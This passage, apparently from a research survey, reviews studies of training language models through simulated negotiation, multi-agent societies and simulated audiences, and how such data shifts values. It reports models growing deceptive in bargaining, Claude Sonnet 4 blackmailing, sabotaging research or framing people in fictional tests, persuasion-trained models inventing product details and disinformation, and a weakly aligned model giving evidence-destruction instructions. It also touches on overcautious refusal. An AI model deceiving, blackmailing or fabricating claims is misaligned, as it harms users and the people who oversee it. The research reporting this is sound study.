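In bargaining, a program can calculate what each side gained, so the reward doesn't have to come from a judge with odd preferences. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used such a reward to train a model with 30 billion parameters. A deal creates value for the two sides to divide, called the surplus, and the trained model captured more than twice the share that far larger models such as GPT-5.4 did.

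A model that gains skill from these conversations can also become less honest. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) studied bargaining in which one side knows more than the other, as a car dealer does about a used car. Training a model to maximise its own gains made it more deceptive, although the reward did not refer to deception and a penalty kept the model close to its starting point. When both sides trained together, they reached one-sided deals that reduced the total benefit.

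An exact reward does no such harm when both sides want the same result. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) had a "student" model solve mathematics problems in conversation with a "teacher" that knew the answer. The student received a reward only if it solved the problem before the conversation ran out of turns. It learned to use feedback better, and this carried over to programming problems. It also improved on tasks where important information arrives bit by bit, although every training problem had been complete from the start. Cook and colleagues made the student more willing to ask questions by first running SFT on conversations in which they had replaced some of its wrong attempts with useful questions.

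### Negotiating against a frozen copy

In most moral disagreements, no program can calculate the right outcome. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a model to resolve such disagreements by rewarding it for the quality of the joint solution rather than for one side's success.

Gemini 3 Pro wrote 1,100 dilemmas and 25 pairs of opposed personas. The dilemmas range from a hospital with one ventilator and two critical patients to a coworker who takes credit for shared ideas. In one pair, a persona wants the fastest possible plan and its opponent wants a perfect one, however long it takes. Some pairs differ more in style than in values, as when one persona wants the answer as a formal memo and the other prefers a casual chat.

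Qwen3 14B, an open model, plays one persona, and a frozen copy of the model at its current stage of training plays the other. Each is told to stay true to its own objective while taking the other's into account. After each round, GPT-4o mini decides whether they have agreed on a concrete plan. If they have, the model in training writes up the solution, and GPT-4o mini scores it from 0 to 5. If they have not agreed after seven rounds, the reward is zero.

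The pair negotiates each dilemma eight times, and GRPO converts the eight rewards into advantages:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_8)}$$

Suppose seven negotiations succeed, with scores of 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3, and one fails, with a score of 0. The mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5.

| Outcome | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Two excellent solutions | 5 | +1.00 |
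| Three good solutions | 4 | +0.33 |
| Two mediocre solutions | 3 | −0.33 |
| No agreement | 0 | −2.33 |

Training makes the text of a dialogue more probable if the dialogue has a positive advantage and less probable if it has a negative one. The updates apply to the negotiation but not to the final write-up, which Anantaprayoon and colleagues consider a simple summarising task. Every word of a dialogue gets the same advantage, even in unhelpful remarks. In *Sotopia-RL*, rewarding all remarks equally was harmful on balance, but here training at least compares eight attempts at the same dilemma.

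A failed negotiation also shrinks the differences between the advantages of the others. If the eighth negotiation had ended in a mediocre agreement with a score of 3, the standard deviation would be 0.78, and the advantages of an excellent and a good agreement would differ by 1.28 instead of 0.67. In a group with a failure, the model learns mostly to agree, and less about which agreement is best.

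### Results of the negotiation training

GPT-5.2 compared the trained model's solutions with those of the starting model and of a single-agent model. The single-agent model was trained for the same overall objective, which Anantaprayoon and colleagues call Collective Agency, but on ordinary open-ended questions without negotiation. GPT-5.2 judged each pair in both orders, and the table omits comparisons where the order changed its verdict. In each cell, the first number is for answers built from the most probable words, and the second is for answers generated with some randomness.

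| Win rate (%) | Conflict resolution | Collective Agency, dilemmas | Collective Agency, open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation training against starting model | 57 / 63 | 59 / 62 | 52 / 63 |
| Single-agent training against starting model | 40 / 42 | 63 / 58 | 69 / 69 |
| Negotiation training against single-agent training | 68 / 73 | 49 / 51 | 38 / 40 |

Single-agent training made the model better at serving the overall objective but worse at resolving conflicts. Its proposals tended to fit the objective but be impractical. Negotiation training improved conflict resolution, and the model reached agreement in about 1.6 rounds instead of 2.1. General abilities stayed much the same. Accuracy rose from 85.5% to 85.9% on a test of following instructions, fell from 28.6% to 26.6% on difficult science questions, and rose slightly on two small sets of mathematics problems.

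These results don't show that negotiating caused the improvement. The single-agent model was trained on tasks like planning a family holiday or tidying a home office, without the dilemmas or the opposed personas. A better comparison would train a model on the same dilemmas and personas, with the same scoring, but have it write the solution without a dialogue. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of these components.

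### Does rewarding agreement teach fairness?

Giving zero reward for disagreement discourages each side from holding out, even when it has good reason to. Anantaprayoon and colleagues note that faster agreement may reflect "premature compromise". The judge that checks for agreement is supposed to reject cases where one side gives in grudgingly, but a conversation still counts as a success if a persona gives up its objective cheerfully.

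But the pressure to agree was probably modest. The model already reached agreement in about 92% of negotiations at the start of training, and only about 3% failed over the whole run. If failures are independent, about one in five groups of eight would contain a failure. Most of the training signal therefore came from differences in the scores for Collective Agency.

Anantaprayoon and colleagues introduced the goal of Collective Agency in an earlier paper, defining it as the continual expansion of agency, with four inseparable aspects: knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. Many people would endorse parts of this, but it is a contestable view of what matters. The scoring instructions list "rigidity" as a mark of the worst solutions, which could count against someone who believes that certain promises or duties allow no exceptions. None of the scores measures fairness directly, for instance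 by checking how much of what it wanted each persona got.

The instructions also favour "synthesis", in which everyone gains, over compromise, in which everyone loses a little. That makes sense when such a solution exists, but if two patients need the same ventilator, one has to go without. In cases like this, a scoring rule that favours synthesis may reward a solution that hides the loss.

In one of the printed examples, a client tells a therapist about a crime for which an innocent person is in prison. One persona defends confidentiality and the other wants justice for the prisoner. They agree that the therapist should guide the client towards confessing voluntarily, and the trained model writes that this "ensures the innocent person is exonerated". That is true only if the client agrees to confess. If the client refuses, confidentiality is fully preserved and the prisoner stays in jail,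 a possibility the solution does not mention. GPT-5.2 nevertheless called the solution realistic and preferred it to both alternatives, which involved anonymous disclosure and were arguably less workable.

The scores themselves may also be unreliable. When GPT-5.2 rescored 100 of the solutions with the same instructions, its scores correlated only weakly with GPT-4o mini's (r = 0.24). Anantaprayoon and colleagues reply that GRPO needs only the right order, and that GPT-5.2's average score did rise with GPT-4o mini's. But solutions that GPT-4o mini had scored 4 averaged 3.42 with GPT-5.2, and those it had scored 5 averaged only 3.58. GPT-5.2, the stronger judge, could therefore easily rank two solutions to the same dilemma in the opposite order.

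### Users who want different things

Disagreement between users causes a different problem, because the same reply can please one and annoy another. In *PB-GRPO*, Wang, Yin and colleagues at Amazon (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on conversations with 128 simulated users who had 32 kinds of hidden preference between them. Claude Sonnet 4 played the users and scored each conversation from 0 to 1 on how well it satisfied them.

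One user is Yining, a design student whose father keeps comparing her with a successful cousin. She opens by saying only that she feels worn out and that someone is always comparing her with somebody else. She wants to be heard, and if the model offers advice or mentions other successful designers, she gives shorter answers and withdraws. Another user under social pressure does want practical advice.

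Ordinary GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a few attempts with one user. If four conversations score 0.60, 0.60, 0.62 and 0.62, that deviation is 0.01, and the tiny differences become advantages of −1 and +1. Preference-batched GRPO changes the denominator:

$$\hat{A}_{q,i} = \frac{r_{q,i} - \mu_q}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $r_{q,i}$ is the score of attempt $i$ with user $q$, and $\mu_q$ is the average for that user. The new term $\sigma_k$ measures the typical spread across all users who share preference $k$. If $\sigma_k$ is 0.10, the same four conversations get advantages of only −0.1 and +0.1, so the model learns little from what may be noise.

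The method satisfied 64% of 100 new users, compared with 55% for ordinary GRPO and 39% for a method that standardises scores across all users. Grouping similar users seems to help, but the preferences may not have been as well hidden as intended. The model apparently saw each user's scenario, and Yining's includes her wish to talk about feeling worn down rather than get another list of things to do better.

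Here the model learns to find out what someone wants and provide it. That is probably good for Yining, but the model would be rewarded in the same way for approving a terrible decision if a user wanted approval. Wang, Yin and colleagues had no people check the scores, so it is also unknown whether real users would be as satisfied as the ones Claude played.

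## What do these methods improve over ordinary preference training?

Stable Alignment and MATRIX both beat ordinary preference training in their developers' own tests. The tests date from 2023 and 2024 and use models that are long out of date, so the size of the gains matters less today than their cause. There are four candidates:

- *A stronger teacher.* If a larger model writes the training text, the small model may simply be copying it.
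- *More computation per example.* Fifty calls to a model may produce a better answer than one call, whatever the calls are for.
- *Richer text.* A critique or a rewritten answer carries more information than a label that marks one answer as better.
- *Interaction.* Agents who respond to one another may raise objections that a single prompt would not.

Only interaction requires a simulated scene. Developers can get the other three without one, and usually for less money.

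### Stable Alignment's scores

Liu and colleagues tested their model on 200 questions that had not come up in the Sandbox, taken from the same Anthropic dataset that had supplied its topics. People rated each answer's alignment from 1 to 10. In an adversarial version of the test, a bad answer follows each question, and the model has to avoid continuing in the same way. The last two columns show accuracy on two tests with unrelated questions. In one, the model has to pick a moral action over an immoral one. In the other, it has to pick the true answer to a question that invites a common misconception.

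| Model | Ordinary questions | Adversarial questions | Moral choices | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (starting model) | 5.49 | 2.52 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| SFT on good answers | 6.31 | 3.49 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| RLHF, open-source version | 5.69 | 5.22 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| DPO | 6.54 | 5.83 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| RRHF | 6.40 | 6.24 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Stable Alignment, imitation only | 6.43 | 6.27 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
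| Stable Alignment, imitation and self-critic | 6.56 | 6.59 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Stable Alignment, all three stages | 7.35 | 8.23 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| ChatGPT, for reference | 7.72 | 8.43 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

In the table, all the methods between Alpaca and ChatGPT used data from the Sandbox, so the results show which training method makes the best use of simulated data. They can't show whether simulated agents give better feedback than people, because none of the small models learned from human preferences. A comparison with human feedback would have been easy to add, since the Anthropic dataset includes human judgments of which answer is better.

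Most of Stable Alignment's advantage comes from training on corrections, as its three rows in the table show. After the imitation and self-critic stages, it scores 6.56 on ordinary questions, practically the same as DPO, so the contrastive loss on its own is about as good as existing methods. The realignment stage, which trains the model to turn a bad answer into a good one, then adds 0.79 points on ordinary questions and 1.64 on adversarial ones. On the misconception test, however, learning to write criticism helped about as much as learning to make corrections.

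The adversarial score probably overstates the gain, because the model was trained on realignment examples with the same format as the test, in which a prompt contains a bad answer and calls for a good one. It is unclear whether the other methods also used such prompts in training. If they didn't, part of the gap reflects the choice of examples rather than the method. However, many real jailbreaks take this form, and familiarity with the format can't explain the gains on ordinary questions or misconceptions.

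Liu and colleagues also had people compare answers from two models at a time, with 1,000 judgments for each pair of models. Stable Alignment won more than half of its comparisons against every method except ChatGPT. People considered it at least as good as ChatGPT 66% of the time on ordinary questions and 69% on adversarial ones. These figures include ties, so people preferred ChatGPT about a third of the time.

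In another study, 206 Americans rated answers on a seven-point scale. Stable Alignment scored 5.52 on harmlessness, close to ChatGPT's 5.69, while the model trained only with supervised fine-tuning scored 4.25. Stable Alignment also scored higher than ChatGPT on engagement (4.68 versus 4.15), possibly because its answers rarely began with "As an AI language model".

### Better teachers, or more of them?

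Liu and colleagues applied the same training to four starting models, including two sizes of Google's PaLM 2.

| Starting model | Ordinary questions, before and after | Adversarial questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 4.34 → 7.30 | 3.28 → 8.25 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 4.59 → 7.38 | 3.59 → 8.29 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 6.21 → 7.49 | 4.34 → 8.39 |
| PaLM 2 Unicorn | 7.33 → 7.55 | 8.31 → 8.44 |

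On ordinary questions, the models started three points apart and ended within a quarter of a point of each other. Distillation would explain this, since they all learned from the same teachers and finished a little below ChatGPT. Raters may also have been reluctant to give higher scores. Either way, a model that was already well aligned gained very little, so the same data would probably barely improve a current model.

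Using somewhat weaker teachers made little difference. When only models trained without a reward model, such as text-davinci-002, played the agents, the LLaMA 2 student scored 7.40 instead of 7.42 on ordinary questions and 8.33 instead of 8.34 on adversarial ones. But text-davinci-002 has 175 billion parameters, 25 times as many as the student, so the experiment doesn't show what happens without a teacher stronger than the student.

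Another experiment comes closer to testing the effect of interaction. Liu and colleagues replaced the society with a single agent that answered questions without peers commenting on its drafts. The toxicity test uses sentence openings that tend to provoke offensive text, and higher scores are better.

| | Before training | Data from one agent | Data from the society |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, ordinary questions | 5.49 | 7.22 | 7.35 |
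| LLaMA, toxicity test | 10.6 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| LLaMA 2, ordinary questions | 5.73 | 7.26 | 7.42 |
| LLaMA 2, toxicity test | 10.9 | 12.2 | 14.2 |

On ordinary questions, a single agent produced more than 90% of the improvement. The remaining difference of 0.13 points for LLaMA may be noise. Each score has a spread of about 1.5 points, and if that is the standard deviation across the 200 questions, the difference is smaller than its standard error. But on the toxicity test, a single agent produced only 29% of the improvement for LLaMA and 39% for LLaMA 2. Peers seem to help mainly when a prompt pushes the model towards bad behaviour.

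Even this result doesn't isolate the effect of interaction, because an agent without peers also receives no written criticism and so has nothing to base a revision on. A better control would have one model criticise its own draft as often as the peers did. The society's data would then have an advantage only if a hundred agents running the same model found flaws that the model misses when it works alone.

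### How MATRIX compares with other methods

Pang and colleagues removed the stronger teacher. In their main experiment, they started the competing methods from the same uncensored 30-billion-parameter model, drew 100 prompts from each of four datasets, and had GPT-4 compare each pair of answers in both orders. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that MATRIX won and lost after fine-tuning. The rest were ties.

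| Competing method | HH-RLHF | SafeRLHF | AdvBench | HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback (RLAIF) | 84 / 10 | 80 / 15 | 71 / 10 | 72 / 10 |
| Critique and revision | 89 / 5 | 81 / 11 | 76 / 6 | 90 / 6 |
| Stable Alignment, rebuilt | 80 / 4 | 80 / 7 | 78 / 13 | 73 / 13 |
| RLCD | 66 / 21 | 62 / 18 | 44 / 41 | 50 / 33 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65 / 26 | 64 / 30 | 74 / 21 | 58 / 33 |

RLCD was the strongest competitor to MATRIX among methods with the same starting model. It creates preference pairs by prompting a model once to be harmless and once to be harmful, which requires no simulated scene and hardly any extra computation. RLCD matched MATRIX on AdvBench, and the gap of 50 to 33 between them on HarmfulQA could still be due to chance.

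The table shows results for a simplified version of Liu and colleagues' Stable Alignment. Pang and colleagues could not get the original training code, so they had the uncensored model play all hundred agents and then ran SFT on the highest-rated answers. Their version has no stronger teacher, no contrastive loss, and no self-critic or realignment stage. When asked how to burn a car to destroy evidence, the trained model listed several ways to do so. The hundred agents apparently couldn't make up for the lack of a well-aligned model, which suggests that much of the original method's success came from OpenAI's models.

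AI feedback was at a similar disadvantage, because a model without safety training had to decide which of two answers was less harmful, and it may have been bad at this. Constitutional AI achieved much better results in 2022 with a larger model. The table therefore shows that simulating consequences improves a poorly aligned model more than asking it which answer is less harmful does, but not that MATRIX would beat AI feedback from a capable judge.

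The instructions given to GPT-4 also affected the results. Pang and colleagues told it to consider harmlessness, helpfulness and level of detail, and models trained with MATRIX give longer answers than before. When they asked about harmlessness alone, using prompts from HH-RLHF, MATRIX's wins against AI feedback fell from 84% to 72% and its wins against RLCD fell from 66% to 46%. Most of the lost wins became ties, so MATRIX still came out ahead, but part of its original lead came from something other than harmlessness.

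Scores also vary between experiments that should agree. With MATRIX running for every question, the 30-billion-parameter model lost to GPT-3.5 Turbo on 33% of HH-RLHF prompts in the main comparison. In a later experiment with the same models and dataset, it lost on 6%. The difference is too large to be due to chance, and the samples or the instructions to the judge may have differed.

### The human ratings

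The best-known claim about MATRIX is that a 13-billion-parameter model surpassed GPT-4 in aligning with human values. The evidence for this is 875 ratings from 35 volunteers, who each compared answers to 25 questions. The 30-billion-parameter model also beat GPT-4 in another 875 ratings.

All of these ratings are of answers to the same 100 harmful questions from SafeRLHF. Volunteers who had to choose the better answer could reasonably prefer an explanation to a bare refusal like GPT-4's on the car-burning question. Explanations do help users, but that is a narrower advantage than better alignment with human values. The test included no harmless questions that merely look dangerous, so an overcautious model would not have scored lower for refusing them.

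Fine-tuning on simulated social scenes did not damage the model's general abilities. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, stayed at 6.99 out of 10. AI feedback lowered the score to 6.60, and a version of critique and revision that trained only on harmful questions lowered it to 5.46.

### What the extra computation buys

MATRIX makes around fifty model calls per question, so it should beat methods that make two or three. Some of the competing methods also use extra computation. In best-of-N sampling, the model wrote 16 answers and a separately trained reward model picked the best. With the uncensored 30-billion-parameter model, MATRIX won 75% to 84% of comparisons against this method. However, choosing among 16 answers helps little if all of them give harmful instructions.

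MATRIX's lead was smaller with Mistral 7B, which had already been trained to follow instructions. It won 48% to 58% of comparisons with best-of-N sampling and lost 10% to 32%. RAIN, a method that repeatedly evaluates and rewrites an answer as the model produces it, needed eight times as much computation as MATRIX. In two tests of ten questions each, MATRIX beat RAIN on five questions and lost on three in the first, and won eight and lost two in the second. These results suggest that extra computation doesn't guarantee better answers, although the tests are too small to settle much.

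More agents and longer scenes made the answers less harmful. A critique of a single event won slightly more than half of its comparisons, and critiques of more than four events won over 70%. But each additional event also adds calls and written criticism, so the experiment doesn't show which of these helped. One could separate them by asking the model fifty times what harm an answer might do, without any characters or story. The results of *Narration-of-Thought* suggest that such plain instructions could produce much of the improvement.

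The quality of the simulator also mattered. When a 7-billion-parameter model both wrote the drafts and simulated the scenes, the results beat GPT-3.5 Turbo 41% of the time. Using a 30-billion-parameter model as the simulator raised this to 61%, while using it only for the drafts raised it to 47%. MATRIX therefore benefits considerably from a stronger teacher, although it was designed to work without one.

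In the most useful ablation, Pang and colleagues added one type of training example at a time and compared the resulting model with the starting model on HH-RLHF. The win rates appear to leave out ties.

| Training data | Wins over the starting model | Wins when MATRIX runs again | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.0% | 6.99 |
| Revised answers to harmful questions | 89.3% | 21.4% | 6.50 |
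| The same, with answers to ordinary questions | 85.2% | 63.3% | 6.94 |
| The same, with dialogues from the scenes | 93.3% | 95.6% | 6.99 |

Without running simulations, the fully trained model had about the same win rate (93.3%) as the starting model did when it ran one for every question (92.0%). Training thus preserved the benefit of simulation with a small fraction of the computation per question. Adding the dialogues to the training data raised the win rate from 85.2% to 93.3%, which suggests that the model learns something from the text of the scenes that it doesn't learn from the final answers. The gain may also come from having more data, and a difference of eight points on 100 prompts is not much larger than chance could produce.

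### General training data from simulated lives

MATRIX-Gen, by Tang and colleagues, instead uses simulation to train a general assistant. It turns the activities of their simulated society, described earlier, into training examples.

After SFT on 10,000 of these examples, the pretrained Llama 3 8B averaged 32.3 on six tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and instruction following. The best of seven competing datasets, cut to the same size, gave 29.7. With Qwen2.5 7B, the corresponding averages were 54.4 and 44.8. Tang and colleagues then added DPO on another 10,000 examples and compared the resulting model with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had trained on more than ten million examples.

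| Test | Trained on MATRIX-Gen data | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 31.3% | 22.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 24.2% | 22.9% |
| Arena-Hard | 22.7% | 20.6% |

The claim that 20,000 examples beat ten million understates the data behind the new model. Llama 3 8B Instruct ran the simulation and wrote the answers, so the new model benefited indirectly from all of Meta's data. The new model's lead on AlpacaEval 2 also shrinks from almost nine points to little more than one when scores are adjusted for answer length. The result is a good example of efficient distillation and shows that well-chosen questions are valuable.

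A reasoning test better isolates the effect of the questions, because the same model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, answered the questions in every dataset. Training on MATRIX-Gen's questions gave an average score of 50.7 on six benchmarks, compared with 46.4 for the best alternative. Most of this gain must therefore come from the questions, although Tang and colleagues also filtered their own set by reasoning length.

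They also tested interaction directly. With the same model and the same question-writing prompt, simulations in which similar agents communicated gave better training data than simulations with random communication or none. This is the clearest evidence in either project that interaction helps. However, it helps by making the questions more varied and realistic, and no agent judges the answers.

### Why ordinary preference data barely change a model's values

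The tests so far mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. Researchers studying current training methods have begun to examine which kinds of data change a model's position on contested questions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and tested them at many points during training. They asked the models 550 questions on eleven topics, such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

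Most of the change happened early in SFT. When Llama 3 3B trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points within about the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca's synthetic examples instead made answers more supportive. The datasets' developers wanted to teach models to follow instructions, but the models also picked up the positions in the examples. Of the relevant examples, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

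Preference training on two widely used datasets then caused shifts that Bhatia and colleagues describe as minimal. Most of their results fit that description, but one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. They found that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually express similar values and differ in tone, length or style. If both answers express the same values, a model can't learn which values to prefer by comparing them.

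To test this explanation, they created 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. Training on these pairs with DPO raised the share of supportive answers about immigration by 53 points when support was the preferred side. When opposition was preferred, the model moved only part of the way toward opposition, because DPO keeps it close to its starting point. Ordinary RLHF hardly moved the model in either direction, at least with a normal penalty for drifting.

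This plausibly gives data from simulated scenes an advantage, because a draft that explains how to rob a bank and a revision that considers the bank's staff differ in much more than style. MATRIX also trains by SFT, the stage at which values change most easily, whereas the competing AI feedback method used DPO, and this difference may explain part of MATRIX's lead.

But developers can also find pairs with a clear difference in values in ordinary preference data, without simulating a scene. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) searched existing preference datasets for pairs in which one answer clearly fitted a given value better. They collected 4,000 pairs for each of 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, and DPO on each set consistently moved models towards the corresponding value.

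Training on one value also changed others in ways that were hard to predict. The similarity between two values' descriptions barely predicted how much training on one changed the other (correlation 0.05). Similarity between the model's internal activations as it applied the two values was a better predictor (0.45). The criteria in Stable Alignment's rating prompt therefore give little indication of what else the training changed. Neither Stable Alignment nor MATRIX came with a broad test for such changes.

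SFT has a drawback of its own. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey questions to which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They varied each group's share of the training data from 0% to 100% and tried five sequences of SFT, DPO and GRPO. When the models answered directly, all five sequences exaggerated the imbalance on questions from training, so if a group had 70% of the examples, the models gave its answer more than 70% of the time. Sequences that ended with GRPO exaggerated the least. Having the models reason before they answered largely prevented the exaggeration.

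Liu, Xu and colleagues then tried to reverse the effect. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture made all eleven of their test models neutral between the parties, including those that had sided almost entirely with one. DPO on a balanced mixture changed the models little. In some cases, training sequences that included GRPO could not restore neutrality with any mixture. SFT on simulated scenes should therefore change a model's values effectively, but it will also exaggerate any one-sidedness in what the agents wrote.

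In the same experiments, student models adopted the value preferences of a stronger teacher even when the training data contained no questions that explicitly asked for opinions. Data such as MATRIX-Gen's could have this effect even though its questions are about work and study.

There is some evidence that SFT is just as important in commercial models. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, applied Gemini's SFT data to a model that had only been pretrained. It concluded that most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour comes from pretraining and SFT together, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team had expected otherwise, and they caution that this may not hold for other companies' models or for future versions of Gemini.

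### Giving reasons works better than selecting good behaviour

If richer text accounts for much of the gain, training on it should also help without a society of agents. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in fictional situations that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They used this older model because it was pretrained before the test was published.

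They first generated similar situations, had a judge remove every transcript in which the model took the tempting but unethical option, and ran SFT on the rest. This was the most obvious remedy, but it had little effect. They then had the model explain its ethical reasoning in its answers, which worked much better. Finally, they tried a quite different kind of data, in which a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice.

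| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour, selected by a judge | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewrite | about 3 million | 19% |

Training on the advice was 28 times as efficient as training on the largest set of temptations, although the advice looked much less like the test. The training had almost no effect unless Claude, after drafting an answer, read the whole conversation together with the relevant section of its constitution and rewrote the answer to fit.

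Kutasov and colleagues' method is close to MATRIX, but uses a passage of the constitution in place of the simulated consequences. Their results show that drafting, criticising and rewriting can be very effective without simulated characters, and on a far more capable model than Wizard-Vicuna. They did not try adding characters, so it remains open whether characters would help. One could test this by keeping their procedure but replacing the constitution with the outcome of a scene in half of the examples, using the same amount of computation for both halves.

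The judge's selection produced a weak result, which matters for methods like SOTOPIA-π that use simulated judges mainly to decide which answers to keep. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) describes a similar problem with Gemini. Removing SFT examples that show an unwanted trait often works surprisingly badly. The traits studied include a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test. A judge that only accepts or rejects answers can't add the reasons that improved the results in Anthropic's experiment.

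Kutasov and colleagues' results are also a reason for caution about Stable Alignment's adversarial score. In their experiments, training on situations similar to the test reduced misbehaviour on the test, but not on audits with different situations. The model trained on advice did best on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit. A jailbreak test in a format that the realignment stage did not cover would show whether Stable Alignment taught the model to resist manipulation in general.

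Results may also depend on what a model learned before it was trained on the scenes. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. MATRIX data may therefore teach one model concern for others and another only a habit of adding warnings.

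## What goes wrong when a model is trained to please a simulated audience?

A simulated audience can reward a model for misleading it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models became slightly more popular and, on most measures, less honest.

### Competing for customers, voters and likes

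Depending on the task, the model writes a sales pitch from the Amazon description of an electronics product, a short campaign speech from the biography of a candidate for the US Congress, or a social media post from a news article. The source texts are real, and the model is instructed to be persuasive but faithful to them. Each task has 1,024 texts for training and another 1,024 for testing.

GPT-4o mini simulates an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Each character reads two competing messages, writes down its thoughts and chooses one. The characters never see the product description, biography or article, so they can't check a claim unless they already know the facts.

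El and Zou used the audience's reactions in two ways:

- *Rejection fine-tuning* keeps the message that most characters preferred, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and discards the other. The model learns to reproduce what was kept by SFT.
- *Text feedback* does the same, but also trains the model to predict what each character thought.

The loss for text feedback is

$$-\log \pi(m_{\text{win}} \mid a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{20} \log \pi(t_i \mid a, m_1, m_2)$$

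where $a$ is the source text, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two messages, $m_{\text{win}}$ is the winner, and $t_i$ is what character $i$ thought. El and Zou set $\lambda$ to 1. The second term resembles the self-critic stage of Stable Alignment, in which a model learns to write its peers' comments.

Each trained model competed against its version from before training, so a win rate of 50% would mean no improvement. GPT-4o then checked every message against its source for particular faults.

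| | Qwen, before | Qwen, rejection | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, before | Llama, rejection | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Win rate (%)* | | | | | | |
| Sales pitches | 50 | 50.1 | 50.5 | 50 | 56.3 | 55.9 |
| Campaign speeches | 50 | 52.4 | 53.0 | 50 | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| Social media posts | 50 | 55.4 | 57.5 | 50 | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| *Messages with a fault (%)* | | | | | | |
| Misrepresentation in pitches | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
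| Disinformation in speeches | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Populist language in speeches | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Unsafe encouragement in posts | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Before training, the model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch praised "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it promised soft, flexible silicone, which the product description does not mention. A news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, but the post the model wrote about it after text feedback gave the number as 80.

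The gain in popularity carried over to real people. El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of sales pitches by Llama. The participants preferred the pitch written after text feedback in 56.2% of 925 choices, compared with 55.9% for the simulated customers. The reported significance is somewhat too high because the calculation treats all 925 choices as independent, although each person made about two dozen.

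### How much worse did the messages become?

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from Llama trained with rejection fine-tuning and the second from Llama trained with text feedback. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures, a 7.5% gain in engagement and 188.6% more disinformation, come from a single trained model.

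The percentage changes in harm are also relative to small counts. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing means about 27 faulty pitches out of 1,024 instead of 23, which could easily be chance. Only the increase in disinformation in Qwen's posts, from about 17 to 49, is clearly too large to be chance on its own. The overall pattern is stronger evidence, since nine of the ten combinations of model and fault got worse under both training methods. The exception was disinformation in Llama's posts, which fell.

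Qwen's sales pitches won hardly more often after training, but misrepresentation in them rose from 0.9% to 1.4% with rejection fine-tuning. Some of that increase may therefore come from fine-tuning itself. Training a control model on randomly chosen messages would have helped test this.

The "disinformation" label covers any figure that doesn't appear in the source, even if it is true, but excludes false claims without numbers. Populist language can be sincere, and whether it is a fault is a political judgment. People checked 20 messages for each type of fault and agreed with GPT-4o on 18 for every type except unsafe encouragement. There they agreed on 16, and GPT-4o missed four of ten cases.

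El and Zou repeated their experiments with simulated audience members defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. On average, misrepresentation again rose, by 18%, and so did populism, by 19%. Disinformation in speeches did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%. The choice of simulated audience therefore affects which faults a model learns.

### Why an invented detail can win

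A character's choice depends on the two messages and its own persona, but not on the source. Saying "silicone" gets the same approval whether or not the case is made of silicone, so the reward is no higher when the claim is true. Making false claims also gives the model an advantage, because an honest pitch is limited to the attractive features the product has.

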